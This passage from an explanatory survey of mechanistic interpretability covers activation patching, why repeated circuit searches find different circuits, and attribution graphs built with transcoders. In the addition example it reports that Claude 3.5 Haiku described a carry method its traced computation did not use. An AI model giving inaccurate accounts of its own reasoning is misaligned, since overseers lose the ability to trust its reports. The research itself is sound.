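4. It repeats this while reducing k, for instance from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large groups can catch a main head together with its backup, and small ones help to separate their effects.

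The final ranking comes from the adjustments recorded along the way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the program on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks: picking the name, matching verbs to subjects, adding two-digit numbers, continuing repeated sequences and keeping track of objects in boxes. They scored the circuits on how much removing them hurt performance on the task ("kill"), how well they performed the task alone (faithfulness), and how much more removing them hurt the intended task than the other tasks ("net"). All three scores favor small circuits.

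| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The average gain over patching single heads was tiny when each model used one setting for all tasks. Choosing settings for each task helped more, especially in finding task-specific heads. The program was also faster on Llama, taking about 15 minutes instead of 97 on the slowest task, but it was slower on the two smaller models.

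The results also give little support for using witnesses (components held fixed) as a general remedy. The best single setting for each of the three models held no components fixed. Holding all the later heads fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama, and improved only the net score on Qwen3. Patching in groups seems to prevent much of the same compensation, since a backup head can't compensate when it is patched together with the main head. The main experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show how well the method works when MLP neurons compensate.

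### What goes in the gap

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three different names. Averages over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit detects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions could also depend on how the prompt is altered and how the change is measured.

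Zero can also be an extreme value for an activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, these are λ = 1 and λ = −1, so an activation of zero is λ = −3. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes the model well past "false" instead of only erasing the difference between true and false. Rushing and Nanda give an example from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, where zeroing a head that supported the correct token could raise that token's logit, purely through the final normalisation. They warn that some replacements produce combinations of activations that no real input would cause.

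Even with a good replacement, removal measures how the model behaves without a component, which a developer needs to know before trying to disable a behaviour. The 5% drop shows that deleting the three name movers would not stop GPT-2 small from picking the right name. But the same figure could mislead someone who wants to know which heads produced "Mary" in the original run, because the recorded contributions show that the name movers did raise the logit for "Mary".

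## Searching repeatedly for the circuit behind a behaviour

Repeated searches for the circuit behind a behaviour mostly return different sets of heads and connections when researchers change the prompts or choose other reasonable settings. If a model had only one circuit for the behaviour, these searches should return much the same set. Researchers still often call the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small "the" circuit for choosing between Mary and John.

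Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the data can't determine its value. Explanations of a network are non-identifiable in the same sense when several incompatible ones pass the same tests equally well. Removal experiments don't rule this out. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in this field, points out that activation patching relies on the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway.

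### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which for two inputs is 1 if they differ. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

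Both formulas give the right output for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. At the input (1, 1), x₁ OR x₂ and x₁ AND x₂ are both 1, while x₁ AND NOT x₂ and x₂ AND NOT x₁ are both 0. Someone who can see inside the network might therefore expect to find out which formula it uses.

The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates that matched the activations of its neurons. On average, 535.8 complete interpretations fitted each circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

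Even a single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only activations above 1.5 count. Both interpretations fit all the recorded activations, and the number of possible combinations multiplies as the circuit includes more neurons.

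As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

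Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks. The counts show that the usual tests can fail to single out an explanation even when researchers can check all the candidates, but not how often this happens in a language model.

### Twenty circuits for one task

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections between its components, too many for anyone to test every possible circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched repeatedly, penalising each new search for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. In each search, their program gives every connection an adjustable score and trains the scores so that the model picks the right name using few connections.

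Two circuits found this way had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. Yet the two shared only 96 connections, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

The team then ran 20 searches. Without the penalty, each circuit had almost 1,000 connections, but only 20 connections were common to all the circuits. With the penalty, the number of shared connections fell to 11. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core. That seems too strong, because 20 random circuits would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20, and the 11 shared connections alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

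Even three of the 11 were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They lead from the input through the first MLP to one attention head in layer 10, and from there to the output. That head is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit for "Mary" in the full model. In the small circuit, the head receives no signal to direct its attention, so it should attend to all the words equally. Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, the head probably lowers the logit for "John" more, leaving "Mary" as the answer. If so, the small circuit gets the right answer in a way that the full model does not, and its accuracy is poor evidence about how the full model works.

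How much the results vary also depends on the standard a circuit must meet. Chen and colleagues used another search method with two goals. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their connections (here and below, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either). When circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%. The stricter goal ruled out many alternatives but still left more than one circuit.

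### Common words and rare words

Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a sixth word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word, a task that requires the same kind of copying whether the words are common or rare.

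The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data and added a mixed condition. They drew three samples for each of the five conditions and searched each model for a circuit on each sample, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, works backwards through a model's connections. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a prompt without the repetition, and drops the connection if the output barely changes.

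In the largest model, most of the apparent difference between the circuits for common and rare words came from repeating the search. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared 37% of their connections on average, and two from different samples of the same band shared only 38.5%.

To test whether the connections found for only one band were specialised for it, Makou and colleagues added them to the connections found in all five conditions. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. The added connections therefore helped with almost any words.

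The connections found in at least three of the five conditions together recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Those found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Most of the connections needed for performance therefore appeared in most searches, but each search left out some that others included.

Circuits did not always transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands reached 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. On a second task, matching verbs to subjects, circuits also transferred well between bands, but the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

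### Checking that the test can detect a difference

Good transfer would mean little if the test could not detect separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task that needs two. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word that appears later in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

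Of ten models, seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and removing MLPs damaged recall but not copying. This confirmed that the rules used different components before any circuit search began. The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests on these six models:

| Measure | Common and rare words, largest Pythia model | Copying and recall, six small models |
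|---|---|---|
| Connections shared within a condition | 38.5% | 78.9% |
| Connections shared across conditions | 36.6% | 21.1% |
| Benefit of condition-specific connections elsewhere, relative to their own condition | 97% | −6% |

The test clearly detected the two mechanisms, which makes the result for word frequency more convincing. However, a task built around two separate rules is an easy case, and mechanisms that compete or overlap in a language model could be harder to tell apart.

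The Pythia study also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. A search selects particular connections, but many studies test the result by keeping every outgoing connection of any component involved. If a circuit contains one of a head's 50 outgoing connections, this test keeps the other 49 too. In the largest Pythia model, it raised the accuracy of the strict core from 12% to about 97%, so a researcher who used only this test would think the core was almost complete.

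### Every subset of twelve neurons

Cammarata's essay, which argued that most neurons have one main function, also described an experiment with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B answered "Scar", but when the researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary. The study used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

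One experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on new questions.

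Comparing these neurons with random ones could not show whether they stored facts about particular capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically about 2.5 in size with a variation of only 0.12. The answer depended on this steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal contained anything specific to Paris.

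Another experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. The answer counted as flipped if "Simba" then had a higher logit than "Scar".

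| Model | Questions flipped by the 12 neurons | Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | Fewest neurons that flip "Scar" to "Simba" | Flipped questions with separate subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets have no neurons in common. In the *Lion King* example, Llama and Gemma need more than half of the 12 neurons for a flip, so any two sufficient subsets must overlap. In Qwen, Yavuz confirmed that four different subsets made the model write "Simba", but all four included the same two neurons. The evidence for separate subsets therefore comes mainly from other questions, for which Yavuz checked only the logits and not the text the model wrote.

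Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this comparison exploratory, having chosen the cutoff after seeing some of the results.

Such a link would follow if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can flip the answer, so the group divides into three separate subsets that can each flip it. If the lead is 7.5, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of eight must overlap. The real effects also roughly added up, though less exactly than in this example. Several subsets can therefore flip an answer even if none is a backup for another, because each neuron contributes a little and the answer depends only on the total.

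### Circuits that were not interchangeable

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers using circuits to meet the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk AI systems document how those systems work. For this use, two competent analysts should arrive at compatible explanations. Mahale returned to GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, including the goal of the search, the replacement for removed activations and the score used to judge circuits. All the options came from published work.

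Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that many components contributed, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28%, was that a few components contributed, mainly in late layers.

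Part of this variation reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. The searches therefore found real structure, but two analysts could still reach different conclusions.

The circuits also behaved differently, which seems to contradict the Pythia study. Mahale used Cohen's kappa to measure how much each pair of circuits agreed on which examples they got right, beyond the agreement their two accuracies would produce by chance. Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

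One likely reason is the quality of the circuits. A third of Mahale's had only 10 connections, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two names. There is no reason to expect circuits that perform near chance to agree. By contrast, Makou and colleagues chose one search threshold per model to balance size and performance, and every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Random guessing would also almost never succeed at their task, because the model must pick one word from its whole vocabulary.

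The studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words and samples but kept the main search method and its settings fixed. In Mahale's data, fixing the sample of prompts lowered the 73.2% by only 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the score used to judge circuits lowered it by 13.8.

However, poor circuits can't be the whole explanation. Mahale's most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, and kappa was still below 0.05. The Pythia study reports plain agreement instead of kappa. In its four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The average accuracy of the circuits in these models ranged from 88% to 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, two circuits would agree on

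0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79%

of examples at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher one. That is almost exactly the range reported. The Pythia circuits may therefore do the same job equally well while making different mistakes, much like Mahale's better circuits.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a similar gap between the model's correct answers and its mistakes. They compared circuits from four sources with the full GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. When the model was right, the circuits gave the same answer 97.3% to 99.5% of the time. When the model was wrong, the circuits gave the same answer only 11.4% to 41.7% of the time. The original 26-head circuit reproduced about 15% of the wrong answers.

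Some of the mistakes that the circuit failed to reproduce came from heads it had left out. When Zhang and colleagues restored selected heads at particular positions in the prompt, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new test set instead of 14.2%, with almost no loss on correct answers. A circuit can therefore pass the usual tests because it explains the model's correct answers, but still lack the parts needed to trace a wrong one.

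### Why several circuits pass the same tests

Some of the disagreement between searches comes from flaws in the methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Even when they measured a connection's effect exactly, it varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Faster methods that estimate the effect from gradients added further errors. The methods then use a cutoff to choose which connections to keep, so a small change in a connection's score can remove it from the circuit.

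Researchers can reduce this kind of noise. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the connections found in most of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a search method that guarantees the circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. However, a search could return the same circuit every time even when several circuits work.

The criteria for a match can also be too loose. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines tests that translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can find a perfect match if the translation may be as complex as they like, so they learn nothing about the network from a passed test. The two cutoffs that turn one neuron into either OR or AND are a simple case of this freedom to choose the translation.

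But some variation between circuits reflects real differences in what the model does. Franco (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced separate circuits for individual Mary and John prompts. The circuits clustered by prompt structure, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. A search over a mixture of prompts would blend these mechanisms, so a different mixture could give a different circuit even with a perfect method.

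Repeated searches may also find different circuits because the network is redundant. GPT-2 small can choose the right name without its main name movers, an example of self-repair. But finding different circuits doesn't by itself show that a model contains several independent mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found direct evidence that searches are unstable and that different small circuits can do the same job. They consider it possible but unproven that the model has independent pathways, and suggest testing this by removing several circuits in a targeted way.

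Chen and colleagues argue that many circuits are available in normal operation, not only after damage. They point out that many connections each add a little to the output, so different selections can add up to nearly the same total. A small difference doesn't change the answer if the right name has a clear lead. For example, if ten components contribute equally and any three are enough, there are 120 circuits of three components. Calling any one of the 120 the source of the answer would be misleading, because all ten components contributed in the original run. This explanation also fits Yavuz's neurons, and it seems more likely to account for most of the alternatives than dozens of separate mechanisms.

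In other cases, having several explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so it can't be unique. "The model copies the earlier word" and a list of the heads that do the copying can both be true. Méloux and colleagues point out that in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may not care which of several accurate explanations they have.

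This defence does not cover explanations that make conflicting claims about the same thing. If one analyst places most of the computation in early layers and another places it in late layers, their accounts conflict rather than differ in level of detail. The two formulas for XOR also imply different values inside the network. They may give the same outputs on ordinary inputs but still lead a developer to expect different results from changing a neuron.

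Most of these problems arise when researchers summarise many prompts in one small circuit. In their statistical study, Méloux and colleagues point out that patching a given connection has one exact effect for a single prompt and a fixed replacement value.

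## Tracing single prompts through language models

Working on one prompt at a time avoids part of this problem, because researchers no longer need a single circuit that fits many different inputs. The best-known method of this kind is Anthropic's, published in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a token the model produced and works backwards to the words of the prompt. The result is an attribution graph, which maps how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output on that prompt. This is the closest any method comes to tracing an output directly, but the trace runs through a partial copy of the model and takes as given where the attention heads attended.

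### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs are hard to trace through because many of their neurons are hard to label and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its inputs. The method therefore replaces the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the MLP's computation. This differs from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a list of activations from a few active features and so describes what a network represents at one point.

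In the simplest version, each MLP gets its own transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The features at layer k have the activations

fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

where xₖ is the residual stream, Eₖ is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and turns the rest into zero. The predicted output of the MLP at layer k is

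ŷₖ = D₁,ₖf₁ + D₂,ₖf₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖfₖ

where the learned matrix Dⱼ,ₖ carries the features of layer j to layer k. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷₖ and the MLP's real output, added up over all layers, and penalises active features.

The team's largest transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million, with 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

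Replacing the 18-layer model's MLPs with transcoder features produced a copy that chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the copy would probably do better on ordinary text. Still, a copy that disagrees this often can't be used to explain the original's answers. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, and the errors grow as a result.

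### Making credit add up

The researchers solve this by correcting the copy for one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token position, they subtract the transcoder's prediction from the MLP's real output. They add the difference back into the copy as a constant, called an error node.
3. They freeze the attention weights, and the divisors used in normalisation, at their recorded values.

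The copy now produces exactly the same logits as the original. The error nodes make up any difference between the two, so the logits would match however bad the transcoder was. The match is therefore no evidence that the copy and the original work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and departs from it further away.

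The next step is to calculate the edges of the graph. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt and wₛ→ₜ is the effect of one unit of s on the input of t. That weight is a sum over the layers from s up to the one before t:

wₛ→ₜ = Σₖ dₛ,ₖ · Jₖeₜ

Here dₛ,ₖ is what s adds to the MLP output at layer k per unit of activation, and eₜ is the list of weights t applies to the stream. The matrix Jₖ combines every route from layer k to t through skip connections and attention heads. Each head on a route multiplies the signal by the frozen attention weight and its own matrices. As with ordinary gradients, one backward pass from t adds up all these routes.

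Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". A feature for capitals has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to the same feature, and an error node adds 0.3. The three edges are 4 × 0.5 = 2, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and 0.3, so the Austin feature receives 3.5 in total.

This sum is possible only because of the freezing. An attention head multiplies a value by an attention weight, and both normally depend on the prompt. If "Texas" raised both, there would be no unique way to divide their joint effect between them, just as there is none for the two inputs of AND. Once the attention weights are constants, every direct influence between features is multiplication by a fixed number, and each source's share is its own term in the sum. JumpReLU applies its threshold after the sum, so it does not affect these shares. Similarly, the input to the earlier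 ReLU neuron divides into 3 and −2, even though there was no obvious way to divide its output of 1.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If N is the resulting table of edges, then N² gives the strength of two-step connections, N³ that of three-step connections, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

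N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then drop the weakest edges. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

They measure the loss with a completeness score, the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors, with important nodes counting for more. Pruned nodes count as errors. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off looked like this:

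| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then read the remaining features' labels and group similar features by hand. The diagrams in published case studies show these groups and often leave out features with an obvious role, such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics.

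### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals, including "Austin". Some edges also run directly from Dallas to Austin.

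Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group of features that promotes capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. To test the Texas step most directly, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

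The researchers keep attention frozen during the intervention, so a direct edge from one feature to another is almost certain to reappear. The informative results are the effects further along the chain, especially the new answer. Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so the team pushes it to a negative multiple of its original value, which may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would cause. Still, the swap to Sacramento is hard to explain if the model never represented the U.S. state.

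Other groups have reproduced the result. In a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for a similar prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. This graph also had a Texas step alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

A graph can also trace part of an answer to a surprising place in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features for that word at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for a different word at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model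 doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the answer showed a different procedure. One group of features estimated the sum as somewhere near 92, another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5, and the two results together gave 95.

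Interventions mostly supported the separation. Suppressing the features for the final 6 weakened the ones-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model output 98. This matches adding 9 to itself in the ones column and keeping the original tens digit. However, suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in texts that contain no addition problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

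Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's stated method and its traced method to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through parameter adjustments that produced a different procedure. Its explanation therefore needn't draw on the features that computed the sum.

The traced method is also open to dispute. A feature that detects two particular final digits works like an entry in a lookup table, and the way features are computed makes some such step necessary. A feature's input is the sum of one part from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the input exceeds the feature's threshold for both of the first two, it must also exceed it for at least one of the others, even though neither of those sums is 5. A feature therefore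 cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

But earlier research found that models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them using something like trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features. In both accounts, the model calculates the sum's final digit and rough size separately, so the evidence that it doesn't carry the 1 is stronger than the evidence that it uses a lookup table.

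Some researchers describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added two particular numbers, but researchers have to compare many prompts to find out how it adds in general.

### How much of the computation a graph captures

Besides completeness, Ameisen and colleagues use a stricter replacement score. It is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can follow all the way back to the prompt without ending at an error node. The team compared two types of transcoder, each with 10 million features, on example prompts for the 18-layer model. In the table, the completeness and replacement scores come from one prompt and the path lengths from another:

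| | Cross-layer transcoder | One transcoder per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

On the first prompt, the two types had almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because errors can arise at more points along longer paths. Cross-layer transcoders also had shorter paths and better scores on average across a larger set of prompts.

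Shorter paths are easier to read but can hide real steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at layer 1. It also hid a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model has that stage, the shorter graph misdescribes the model.

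These scores apply only to the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the original model behaves as the graph predicts. They removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked all the effects in the same order. This is good evidence that the graphs pick out important connections, at least over a few layers.

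Predictions across more layers were much less accurate. When the researchers made the same change in the copy and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies compounded with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model adjusts its divisors after a change and the copy can't.

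The team roughly estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. They are evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but not that the method would work on whichever answer a user asked about.

### Where the trace breaks off

The frozen attention weights cause some of the clearest failures. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the word to its source, with strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output. But it doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

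The problem is worse in a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options. It omits the key step, in which the model identifies the right date, because that step affects the answer by changing attention.

Error nodes can block a trace completely. In another test, a user wrote a request in scrambled letters and odd capitals for a program to steal passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, presumably because the transcoder had been trained on little text like it. An error node has no inputs in the graph, so the researchers couldn't tell which parts of the request had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual prompts, which are often the ones people most want to explain.

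Inactive features cause a less visible gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and the model answers. If the model makes up an answer about someone it knows little about, part of the reason may be that these features were wrongly suppressed. A standard graph would omit them because it contains only active features. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented Michael Batkin. That requires a good guess about what to compare, since tens of millions of other features are also inactive.

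Features are also hard to label accurately. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", expecting to find a feature that promotes the word. No feature was active on all twelve. Each promoted the word in only some contexts, so a label such as "promotes 'during'" would be too broad for any of them.

### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. A head's attention score, before softmax, comes from multiplying a query by a key. If the residual stream at each of the two positions is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

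score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · Wvⱼ) + remainder

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position. Their directions are uᵢ and vⱼ, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the head's attention. The remainder contains constants and errors.

For Aunt Sally, this revealed two stages. Some heads first copied information from "Aunt" to the name after it, because features for a first name matched features for a title. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" because their queries matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of all heads, the model named generic aunts. If they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer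 than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating, as in self-repair.

The multiple-choice trace also improved. The heads that carried "B" to the output attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the answer. Kamath and colleagues then tried to find out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They found features for that date and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the connection between them.

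When the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about a banana's colour, some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour in the question fitted and others when it did not. These two groups led to "Yes" and "No" respectively. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

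With this extension, identifying the heads behind one long edge soon becomes impractical, because the number of chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Their edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, which gives up part of the benefit of using transcoders. The method also explains each attention score separately, although softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the score of another, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

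Other researchers still regard the problem as open. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) notes that researchers lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components, such as the categories that words belong to.

### Tracing neurons directly

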